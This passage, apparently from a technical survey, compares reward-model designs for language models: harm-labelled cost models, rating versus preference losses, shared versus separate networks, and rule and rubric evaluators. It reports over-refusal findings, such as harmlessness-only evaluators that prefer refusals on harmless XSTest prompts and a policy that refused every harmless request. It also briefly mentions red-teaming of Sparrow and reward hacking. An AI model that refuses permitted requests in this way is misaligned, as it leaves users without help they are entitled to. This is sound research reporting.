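Ranking stayed fairly steady, but classification fell by about 11 points after the first round. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts designed to defeat the current model, and a better-behaved policy generated the answers, so the remaining harm was probably harder to spot.

The share of harmless answers in the training pairs also rose, from about 49% in the first round to about 89% in the third, which makes the rounds difficult to compare. If the test data had the same mix, a model that called every answer harmless would have been more accurate than the cost model in the third round. To judge the cost model, a developer would need to know how many harmful answers it caught and how many harmless ones it flagged as harmful.

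The comparison with a model trained without labels is more informative. On the first round's data, an ordinary pairwise loss reached 69.5% accuracy on ranking but only 55.4% on the harm labels, which is close to chance. The cost scores of harmless and harmful answers overlapped so much that no other threshold would have separated them well. Adding the labels raised classification accuracy by 40 points and ranking accuracy by 5. Some of the ranking gain probably comes from the annotation rules, which put every harmless answer above every harmful one, so a model that predicts the labels correctly will also order many pairs correctly.

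Llama 2's developers found a similar benefit when they added a term for harm labels to their harmlessness evaluator's training loss. The evaluator detected 90.4% of harmful answers, up from 73.0%, but its ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. Even then, it ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly when only one answer was harmless, but fewer than 60% when both were harmless or both were harmful.

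Those harder pairs may explain why labels alone are a poor training signal. When Dai and colleagues trained a policy with the score of a plain harm classifier instead of the cost model, its harmlessness improved much less, although they show the size of the gap only in a graph. They believe that the policy learns which direction to move in from comparisons, while labels supply the threshold. If annotators label both a mildly harmful answer and a very harmful one as harmful, training does little to separate the classifier's scores for them, so the policy may get little credit for replacing the very harmful answer with the mildly harmful one.

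### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

Developers often have to choose between collecting ratings and comparisons, but most results don't show which is better because the datasets contain different prompts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* avoids this problem by collecting both for the same prompts. Annotators graded both answers to a HelpSteer2 prompt, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The NVIDIA team dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness grades, so the two kinds of label contained largely the same information.

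The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on each kind of label. It tested the evaluators on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the average accuracy over four categories: easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error on five criteria | 92.4 |
| Ratings, squared error on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
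| Preferences, ordinary pairwise loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then ordinary pairwise loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairwise loss with margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best rating model and the best preference model scored about the same, 93.0 and 92.7. With a test of this size, chance alone could move a score by roughly half a point. The NVIDIA team concluded that the form of the label matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. In support of this, weighting preferences by strength raised the score by 1.2 points.

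The best way to use both was to train on helpfulness ratings first and then train the same network on preferences weighted by strength. The ratings give the network a sensible starting point, and the comparisons then separate answers with equal grades. With the ordinary or margin loss, the second stage did not improve on the helpfulness model. For the last row, the team used extrapolation, moving the network's weights further in the direction they had changed during the second stage. The team searched for the best distance, so some of the 0.4-point gain, to 94.1, may be luck.

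The model trained on all five criteria scored slightly lower on RewardBench than the one trained on helpfulness alone. But RewardBench only tests whether a model picks the better answer overall, so it doesn't measure whether the model can identify an answer as correct but too long. The team's early attempts to convert ratings into preferences worked comparatively poorly, so it seems worth asking annotators to compare answers directly if a developer wants to train on comparisons.

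### Learning the uncertainty

A score of 2 for correctness could mean that the evaluator is sure the answer is half right, or that it has no idea. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a head that, as in distributional preference learning, gives a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, here for each HelpSteer2 criterion. Their main loss measures how improbable the annotator's grade g is under a normal distribution with that mean and spread. Leaving out a constant, it is

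loss = log σ + (g − μ)² / (2σ²)

A large σ reduces the penalty for errors but raises the first term. If the grade is 4 and the mean is 3, the loss is 0.50 when σ is 1. It rises to 1.31 when σ is 0.5, because the prediction is overconfident, and to 0.82 when σ is 2, because the prediction is underconfident. Over many answers, the best σ matches the typical size of the error. That error includes the network's own weaknesses as well as real disagreement between annotators, especially since the published HelpSteer2 data give one combined grade per criterion rather than each annotator's grade.

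The team also tried drawing a score from the distribution and taking its squared error. On average, this loss equals (μ − g)² + σ². The second term is smallest when σ is 0, so training shrinks the spread for every answer, even when people disagree about it. In practice, σ fell to about 0.01.

Oddly, this version ranked answers better. The next table shows RewardBench scores for evaluators that started from two existing reward models, Skywork-RM and FsfairX-RM.

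| Training on HelpSteer2 | From Skywork-RM | From FsfairX-RM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary squared error | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Squared error on a random draw | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Mean and spread, first loss | 91.7 | 87.6 |

Lou and colleagues think the random draws act as noise that makes the evaluator more robust. But they averaged the weights of two separately trained networks for this version and not for the one with the first loss, which may explain part of the difference. Skywork-RM had already learned from HelpSteer2, so its small changes are weak evidence about any of the losses.

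The first loss is still the better choice when a developer wants to know which scores to trust. On about 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy rose when the researchers discarded the answers with the most uncertain scores. A policy trained using every score beat its starting model 60.2% of the time, and penalising answers with very uncertain scores clearly raised this win rate.

To detect gaps in what the evaluator had learned, Lou and colleagues also trained three evaluators from different random starting points and measured how far their scores diverged. Both the spread and the divergence were larger on multiplication problems with random numbers, which the team used as unfamiliar material. This is an easy test because arithmetic looks nothing like ordinary conversation, so an evaluator could pass it and still give a confident but wrong score to a persuasive falsehood.

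### Newer losses

To combine the strengths of comparisons and ratings, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on the sum of the pairwise loss for an overall score and the squared errors for several criteria. The preference pairs and the graded answers can come from different datasets. The researchers tested evaluators in policy training and best-of-n selection, using prompts unlike the evaluators' training data and a larger reward model to judge the results. Joint training worked better than either a plain preference evaluator or two separately trained models with averaged scores. In best-of-n selection, the separate pair did worse than the preference evaluator alone, because the weak rating model made the average less reliable.

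Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average score on the criteria. One assumption is that answers graded higher on the criteria also tend to be preferred overall. This is reasonable for helpfulness and coherence, but less so for helpfulness and harmlessness when a user asks for something dangerous. The judge in the experiments was a model trained on preferences, so people might rate the answers differently.

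*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes back to preference pairs but has the evaluator predict a probability for each grade on a fixed scale. The chosen answer wins if its grade is higher than the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen answer has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for grades 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected answer has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen answer wins with a 2 against a 1 (0.3 × 0.5) or with a 3 against a 1 or 2 (0.6 × 0.8), for a total probability of 0.63. The loss is the negative logarithm of this number. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every answer's quality varies in the same fixed way around its score, whereas here the predicted grade probabilities can also have two peaks when annotators are split.

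Comparisons alone don't determine what a grade means, so this method can also use labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to confine each answer to part of the scale. These labels serve a similar purpose to the harm labels in the cost model, and only some of the data needs them. An evaluator of 32 billion parameters averaged 68.9 on three benchmarks with the labels and 68.5 without them, compared with 64.3 for a Bradley-Terry model of 27 billion. The average leaves out RewardBench because some training sets overlap with it, which is also a reason to treat the small differences in the earlier tables with caution. The lead over the Bradley-Terry model comes almost entirely from one benchmark, and on another the Bradley-Terry model scored 3.7 points higher. The underlying networks also differ, so these results aren't enough to conclude that the new loss is generally better.

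The best loss may also depend on whether the evaluator reads answers together or one at a time. In *Robometer* (2026), which scores videos of robots carrying out instructions, a network that reads two videos together and predicts the preferred one ranked attempts much better than a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.66, compared with 0.33. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found the opposite for text. Of the evaluators that the NVIDIA team trained itself, those that read both answers together scored at most 90.0 on RewardBench, below all those that scored answers one at a time.

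## Separate networks or one network with several outputs

A developer who wants one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness can train two separate networks, or one network with two output heads that share its features. Either design can use the losses described above. The designs differ in whether training on one criterion interferes with learning the other, how much annotation they need, how much compute scoring an answer takes, and how much a developer has to retrain when one of the scores is wrong.

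### Two networks in Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that a single model would have to both pick the better answer and distinguish ordinary prompts from attempts to provoke harm, because the kind of detailed, obliging answer that suits a request for a recipe is bad when someone asks how to make a poison.

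Both reward models started as copies of the chat model, with a head that outputs a score in place of the layer that predicts the next word. This gives them the same knowledge as the policy, which makes them less likely to reward an invented fact.

Neither reward model trained on one criterion alone:

- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts from Meta's harmlessness comparisons and from open-source datasets.
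- The harmlessness model trained on all of Meta's harmlessness comparisons and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Helpfulness comparisons, from Meta and from open-source datasets, made up 10% of its training data.

The 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were harmless. Annotators couldn't choose between two such answers based on harm, so they probably chose the more useful one. The harmlessness score therefore includes a little helpfulness.

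The team then tested each model on both kinds of comparison. The table shows how often each model ranked the two answers correctly, for all test pairs and for those where annotators had called one answer "significantly better".

| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Harmlessness, all | 62.8% | 64.5% |
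| Harmlessness, significantly better | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each model did better on its own criterion, but the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on harmlessness, while the harmlessness model was 7 points behind on helpfulness. The training data may explain this difference, since the helpfulness model had a larger share of the other criterion's comparisons. The small gap on harmlessness still matters, because on the clear-cut pairs the harmlessness model was wrong 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1%.

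These figures compare two specialized models. Touvron and colleagues don't report how a single model trained equally for both criteria would have done. They say only that the conflict between the criteria "may confuse" a reward model. In one example from their appendix, an explanation of how fraudsters set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness. In another, a refusal to explain how to sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness. The team picked these examples to illustrate the conflict, and they are a good argument for having two scores, but two heads on one network could produce the same scores.

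Some developers continued to train separate models after Llama 2. DeepSeek describes two in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average difference. The company trained the harmlessness model on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

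DeepSeek's two models also score different text. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, so that it interferes less with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scores the reasoning too, since harmful content can appear there. This is easy with two networks, whereas a single network given all the text would pass features of the reasoning to the helpfulness head.

During policy training, each prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the harmlessness set, and only the matching model scored the answers. This avoids running both models on every answer, but a reply to a prompt in the harmlessness set is not penalized for being needlessly unhelpful. Llama 2 instead used a rule to combine its two scores. We can't tell from one company's method how common separate models are today, but the design was still in use after Llama 2.

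### Interference in a shared network

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) provide the missing test of a joint model in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained three kinds of reward model from each of six small language models in the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. One kind learned from the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, one from the harmlessness comparisons, and one from both. With three random seeds for each, they trained 54 reward models in total.

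Mixing the criteria cost little on helpfulness. Averaging the accuracies that Tanwar and Atanasova report for 17 helpfulness tests gives 51.3% for the helpfulness-only models, 50.3% for the mixed models and 43.9% for the harmlessness-only models. (Some tests offer more than two answers, so guessing would score below 50%.)

The clearest losses were on some of the harmlessness tests. In Do Not Answer, where the reward model should prefer a refusal, the harmlessness-only models were right 88.7% of the time. The mixed models were right in only 33% of the cases that at least one of the two specialists got right. Tanwar and Atanasova call this share "retention". It averaged 57% on the helpfulness tests and 62% on the harmlessness tests.

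These averages make interference look worse than it is, because a retention of 50% is possible without any. If two models guess at random between two answers, at least one of them will be right on 75% of the pairs, and a third model that also guesses will get half of those right. But retention on Do Not Answer is well below 50%, so the mixed models must often have preferred the answer that complied.

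The problem may come partly from the amount of data for each criterion. Touvron and colleagues count 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, so about 74% of the combined data concerns helpfulness. Giving the harmlessness comparisons more weight might have helped. Anthropic's earlier experiments with such weights also suggest that the problem is less severe in larger networks.

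The specialists were not ideal either. XSTest contains dangerous prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The harmlessness-only models were right on 98.7% of the prompts that should be refused and 5.8% of those that should be answered. They had mostly learned to prefer refusals. A developer who trains such a model separately depends on the helpfulness score and the combination rule to correct that preference.

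To find out where the interference comes from, Tanwar and Atanasova picked the 10% of neurons in each specialist with the highest average activity on its training criterion. Switching off these neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Switching them off in the helpfulness-only models lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised harmlessness accuracy.

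Nearly half of the selected neurons were the same for both criteria. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model shifted its behaviour in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model. This is good evidence that the two criteria compete for the same parts of a small network. A larger network has more neurons to divide between the criteria, but the study didn't test whether it divides them.

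### Giving each criterion its own head

The mixed models in that study had one head, so a single number had to serve both criteria. Separate heads give each criterion its own number, although they still share the features underneath. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on the same 7-billion-parameter network, which reads images as well as text. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, supplied all the labels. It rated each answer from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and assigned each criterion a weight for that request.

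The table shows how often each arrangement ranked two answers correctly when their labelled scores were at least 2 points apart.

| Arrangement | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head for the total | – | – | 79.1% |
| Two heads first, then a small network to combine them | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| All outputs trained together | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Training all the outputs together raised accuracy on the weighted total by 17 points over the single head. A likely reason is that the separate labels provide information about why an answer deserves its total, as separate labels also did in *Safe RLHF*.

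The middle arrangement had a disadvantage that has little to do with the order of training. Its small network, as Wen and colleagues describe it, receives only the scores from the two heads, so it can't tell whether the request calls for more weight on harmlessness. The test answers also came from the project's own data, with labels from the same GPT-4o procedure, so people might rank them differently. The result still gives a developer who has labels for both criteria and wants one network a reason to train a head for each instead of adding the labels up beforehand.

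### ArmoRM: many heads on a frozen network

One way to prevent new heads from interfering with each other is to leave the shared network unchanged. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, do this in ArmoRM, an evaluator with heads for 19 objectives. These include helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. ArmoRM is built in four steps:

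1. The team took a version of Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, that other researchers had already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. They removed its head and froze the rest, so that further training would not change it. For each prompt and answer, the frozen network produces a list of features.
2. They fitted a linear layer to ratings from eight datasets, using squared error. Each objective has its own set of weights, and its score is a weighted sum of the features.
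3. They corrected the scores for verbosity, because most of them rose with the length of the answer.
4. They trained a gate, a small network that reads the features of the prompt and decides how much each objective should count. It learned from ten datasets of preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stayed frozen.

The second step takes very little compute. Since the network never changes, the team could compute the features once, save them, and fit all 19 heads on an ordinary processor. They trained the gate on a single graphics card. Llama-3 8B produces 4,096 features, so the 19 heads have about 78,000 weights in total, roughly a thousandth of 1% of the network's size.

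The verbosity correction subtracts part of the verbosity score from each of the others:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r(verbosity)

Here rᵢ is the original score for objective i, and the team chose λᵢ so that the corrected score r′ᵢ was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. If helpfulness scores typically rise by 0.3 for each extra point of verbosity, a λ of about 0.3 removes the trend. The gate couldn't penalize verbosity because its weights are never negative.

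Longer answers sometimes really are more helpful, and the correction removes that part of the relationship too. It also removes the correlation only on average, so verbosity and helpfulness could still be correlated for a particular kind of prompt, such as a request for a detailed plan.

The final score is the sum of the corrected scores, each multiplied by its weight gᵢ from the gate:

score = g₁ · r′₁ + g₂ · r′₂ + … + g₁₉ · r′₁₉

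The weights add up to 1. Suppose only two objectives matter, and a refusal scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a detailed answer scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the prompt asks about explosives and the gate gives harmlessness a weight of 0.8, the refusal wins by 0.76 to 0.34. If the prompt is a math problem and the harmlessness weight is 0.1, the detailed answer wins by 0.83 to 0.27. A developer can look up the weights and scores to see why an answer won, which isn't possible with a single score.

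On the original RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network. The improvement came mainly from reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and hard chat (from 65.1 to 76.8), while the easy chat score fell from 99.4 to 96.9. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model scored 89.3. These totals include a fifth category at half weight, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier four-category averages.

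The whole gain of 5.4 points can't be credited to having several heads, because ArmoRM also added the verbosity correction, the gate and a great deal of data, and Wang and colleagues don't test these separately. Zhang and colleagues count 585,400 rated examples for the heads and 1,004,400 preference examples for the gate. The result shows that the frozen features already contained information that the original head didn't use, since every ArmoRM score is still a weighted sum of those features.

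Some of ArmoRM's rating data came from AI models instead of people. In UltraFeedback, one of its sources, GPT-4 rated about 240,000 answers on objectives such as honesty and truthfulness. A head trained on these ratings predicts how GPT-4 would rate an answer's honesty, which may differ from how a careful annotator would rate it. ArmoRM is therefore better evidence for the design of the network than for learning criteria from human annotation.

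### Training the shared network on both kinds of label

Freezing the network also prevents it from learning anything new about a criterion. In the joint training described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues update the shared network along with one head for overall preference and others for the separate criteria.

They argue that the two kinds of label are complementary. Preference pairs are plentiful and train the network to separate better answers from worse ones, while the scarcer ratings train it to separate answers that differ in correctness or verbosity. Because all the heads use the same features, each can benefit from the labels used to train the others.

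The table gives their RewardBench scores for the networks Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2B. The preference head had 40,000 examples in the rows marked HelpSteer2 and 400,000 in those marked UltraFeedback.

| Network and ratings | Preference head alone | Preference head, joint | Criterion heads alone | Criterion heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
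| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training helped in every row. The preference head gained more with 40,000 examples than with 400,000, as one would expect if the ratings were making up for missing data. With Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, though, the criterion heads' score in the hard chat category fell from 65.1 to 61.0.

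A joint network also trains on more data than the networks it is compared with, which could explain some of its gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with no extra annotation. They combined the ratings on the different criteria to decide which answer in each pair was better, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the ratings and these preferences together. Scores from its criterion heads rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. The second loss seems to help even when it adds no new information. But the starting scores were close to chance, so a well-trained evaluator might gain less.

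In a further comparison, the team added a gate like ArmoRM's. Their 7-billion-parameter evaluator scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. The 0.2 difference is too small to mean much, and the smaller model had 40,000 preference examples in addition to HelpSteer2, so this is weak support for their claim that a small model beat a large one. More impressively, their 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 over four categories with about a sixteenth of the data.

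Zhang and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, joint training gives more accurate scores than training either kind of head alone. The proof assumes that one set of features is ideal for both kinds of label. This is plausible for HelpSteer2, whose helpfulness and correctness grades nearly always rise and fall together, but less so for HH-RLHF, where Tanwar and Atanasova found shared neurons with opposite effects on helpfulness and harmlessness. The two studies are compatible, because sharing a network can help when the criteria usually favour the same answer and hurt when they don't.

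### Cost, repair and the choice of design

A shared network saves more memory and computation as the number of criteria grows. At two bytes per parameter, a network of 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Nineteen separate networks of that size would need 304 gigabytes, and every answer would have to pass through all of them. With only two criteria, separate networks double the memory and computation, which a developer may accept. They don't necessarily perform better, however, since Zhang and colleagues' joint network outperformed two separately trained ones while using about half as many parameters in total.

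Sharing also helps when a criterion has few labels. Sparrow's rule against sexual aggression, for example, has 284 ratings. A separate network would have to learn the rule from those ratings alone, whereas a head on a shared network can use features learned from thousands of other judgements. A head on a frozen network needs even fewer ratings, provided the features already distinguish breaking the rule from following it.

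Separate networks are easier to repair. If users find a new way to get dangerous advice past the harmlessness evaluator, a developer can retrain that evaluator without changing the helpfulness scores. In a jointly trained network, the same repair alters the shared features, so the developer has to test every head again and may have to adjust any fixed threshold. ArmoRM is in between, because a developer can refit one head without affecting the others, but the gate was trained on the old scores and may need retraining. If the frozen features don't capture the problem at all, refitting the head won't help.

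This advantage is smaller when all the evaluators need regular retraining anyway. Llama 2's developers collected new comparisons every week, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers change. A new policy changes the answers that both networks score, so both needed retraining.

The choice depends mainly on how often the criteria conflict. For correctness, coherence and overall helpfulness, a shared network with a head for each is the sensible starting point, because learning to predict one label helps with the others and separate networks would need a lot of computing power to produce similar scores. For helpfulness and harmlessness, separate networks make more sense if the networks are small, each criterion has plenty of data, or the two evaluators should read different text, as they do at DeepSeek. Two heads on one large network may do just as well if the labels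 are balanced.

None of these studies compares large separate networks with one large network that has several heads, using the same human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer can run a smaller version of this comparison before choosing. The most useful test pairs are those where one answer is more helpful and the other is less harmful, because these pairs are why two scores are needed, and a model can do badly on them while its average accuracy over all pairs stays high.

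## Evaluators that read the criterion as text

A network with a head for each criterion can score only the criteria its developers trained it on. To add another, they must collect labels and fit a new head. The alternative is to give the evaluator the criterion in words, together with the prompt and the answer, and have it judge whether the answer meets that criterion. One model can then score many criteria, and a developer can try out a new criterion by writing a sentence. But the model may interpret the sentence differently from the person who wrote it.

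### Sparrow's rule reward model

Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue model from 2022, had an early evaluator of this kind. Its rule reward model takes a dialogue and the text of one rule, such as the rule against threatening statements, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule anywhere in the dialogue. Glaese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model that also generated Sparrow's replies. They trained it to answer a question about the rule with "Yes" or "No", matching the annotator's judgement. The score therefore comes from the model's next-word probabilities, without an added output head.

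All the rules share one network, so checking the same dialogue against more rules takes relatively little extra compute. The team also froze the lower 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers so that the policy and all the evaluators could share one copy of them.

Specific rules had raised agreement between annotators, and the team tested whether such rules also help the evaluator. It trained two classifiers on the same 538 dialogues, holding back 30% for testing. One took the dialogue and each rule as input, and its highest probability for any rule was its score for whether Sparrow had broken at least one. The other took only the dialogue as input and used a new head to predict whether Sparrow had broken any rule. The table gives the probability that each classifier scores a randomly chosen rule-breaking dialogue above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 0.5.

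| Training data | Reads the rules | Reads only the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The classifier that read the rules did better with half the labels than the general one did with all of them. Needing fewer labels is useful for harms that are unpleasant to annotate. The test set held only about 160 dialogues. The classifiers also differed in how they gave their answers, one in words and the other through a new head, so the wording of the rules may not explain the whole gap.

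The final version of Sparrow combined reinforcement learning with choosing the best of eight candidate replies. People who tried to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made the replies more popular but had also made rule-breaking more common, so the rule model provided information that the preferences lacked. Sparrow improved at following some rules, but not those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice.

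Some biases grew during the same training. The rule model judges one dialogue at a time, so it can't detect a pattern that shows only across many. Sparrow could obey the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention women when users ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues measured such patterns with a score that runs from −1, if a model always answers against the stereotype, to 1, if it always answers in line with it. The average score rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.10, on questions about people that didn't include enough information to answer, and it rose in 10 of 11 categories. It also rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10, on a test of how models interpret pronouns. Much of the change on the unanswerable questions seems to come from the trained model saying "I don't know" less often.

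### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Sparrow's developers needed thousands of rated dialogues to train their rule model. By 2024, large language models could answer simple questions about a text without such training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used this ability at OpenAI to replace most of the human labels for harmlessness. Human labels had caused problems when, for example, some annotators ranking replies to requests about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Correcting such a habit often means collecting the labels again.

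Their method has four steps:

1. Researchers write propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it criticises the user's morals.
2. A language model, the grader, reads the prompt, the answer and instructions for one proposition. Its probability of replying "yes" becomes a feature φ.
3. Rules set out which propositions should be true for each type of request. If the policy ought to refuse, an apology is good and a lecture is bad. If the request is harmless, any refusal is bad.
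4. A short training run finds a weight w for each feature.

The total reward for an answer is then

R = r + w₁ · φ₁ + w₂ · φ₂ + … + w_N · φ_N

where r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, and N is between 18 and 23, depending on the type of request.

To fit the weights, the team had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules rank the four, and training reduces this loss for each pair:

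loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is 0 once the better answer's score leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 0.2 and a scolding one 0.4. Without the rules, the loss is 1.2. If the grader estimates the probability of moral criticism as 0.05 for the polite refusal and 0.95 for the scolding one, a weight of −2 on that probability changes the totals to 0.1 and −1.5, and the loss falls to 0. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

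For the rules themselves, the researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for a model trained with about 0.5% as much computation.

The team then compared three policies. Researchers who couldn't see which policy had written an answer judged the results.

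| Training data | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness and human harmlessness labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it falls sharply if either is low. The rule-based policy had the highest F1, but the policy trained on human labels was more harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier from Meta, classified 98.8% of that policy's answers as safe, compared with 95.2% of the rule-based policy's. A developer who worries more about harm than about needless refusals could reasonably choose the human labels.

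The comparison also depends on how the team collected those labels. The first policy trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, because only a third of the harmless prompts in the data came with a bad refusal for the reward model to learn from. Mu and colleagues added refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the corrected policy. Better-balanced data might have closed more of the gap. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because they directly penalise any needless refusal the policy writes.

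The two methods also work together. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on human harmlessness labels, a smaller policy's refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 16 percentage points. They expect rules to be harder to write for qualities such as the coherence of an essay, and suggest using human preferences for those.

### From a rubric to a score

OpenAI's propositions were the same for every request of a given type. Many evaluators from 2025 and 2026 instead use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular prompt. A language model, called the judge, reads the rubric and the answer together and assesses the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses 7 to 20 rubric items per prompt, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

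*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from the technology company Huawei, describes the whole process for questions about images. Several language models each draft a rubric, and a further step merges the drafts. Each item has a criterion, a reference answer and a weight from 1 (helpful) to 3 (key). The judge marks an answer three times, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item, and the median counts. The score is the weighted sum of the marks.

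Suppose a user shows the model a bar chart and asks which year had the highest sales and how much sales had grown. The table shows invented median marks for two answers.

| Criterion | Reference | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the best year | 2023 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the growth over the previous year | 15 units | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads both bars correctly | 80 and 65 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
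| Mentions the footnote | Excludes online sales | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Answer A scores 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5, and answer B scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 8. If the judge's three marks for A's growth figure were 0, 0.5 and 0, the median is 0, so the stray half mark has no effect. A developer can see that A lost because of its arithmetic, which a single score of 5 from a trained network wouldn't reveal.

Other rubrics include faults with negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

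reward = (weights of desired criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sizes of all weights added together)

If two desired criteria are worth 5 and 3 points and a fault is worth −4, an answer that meets only the first criterion and avoids the fault scores (5 + 4) / 12 = 0.75. An empty answer scores 0.33 because it also avoids the fault. A developer who wants a useless answer to score 0 needs another formula or an item that catches empty answers.

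Yu and colleagues tested an open judge with 30 billion parameters on five sets of human and model preferences between answers about images. Its average accuracy was 71.7% without rubrics and 74.8% with them, almost level with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 (74.9%). Skywork-VL Reward, a reward model trained to output a score, reached 68.9%. Telling the judge to reason step by step without a rubric lowered its accuracy to 69.2%, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain from rubrics.

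The frontier models that write the rubrics may have passed on knowledge through them, since the reference answers tell the judge what to look for. The rubrics also lowered accuracy slightly on one of the five sets. The result supports using a strong model once per prompt to write a rubric and a cheaper judge to apply it to many answers, but it doesn't show that the judge could have written an equally good rubric.

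### Criteria taken from human feedback

A language model that writes criteria may miss things that people care about. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) start instead from what people wrote about actual answers. "Binary" means yes or no, and "flexible" means that the criteria vary. The NVIDIA team used a dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written comments per answer.

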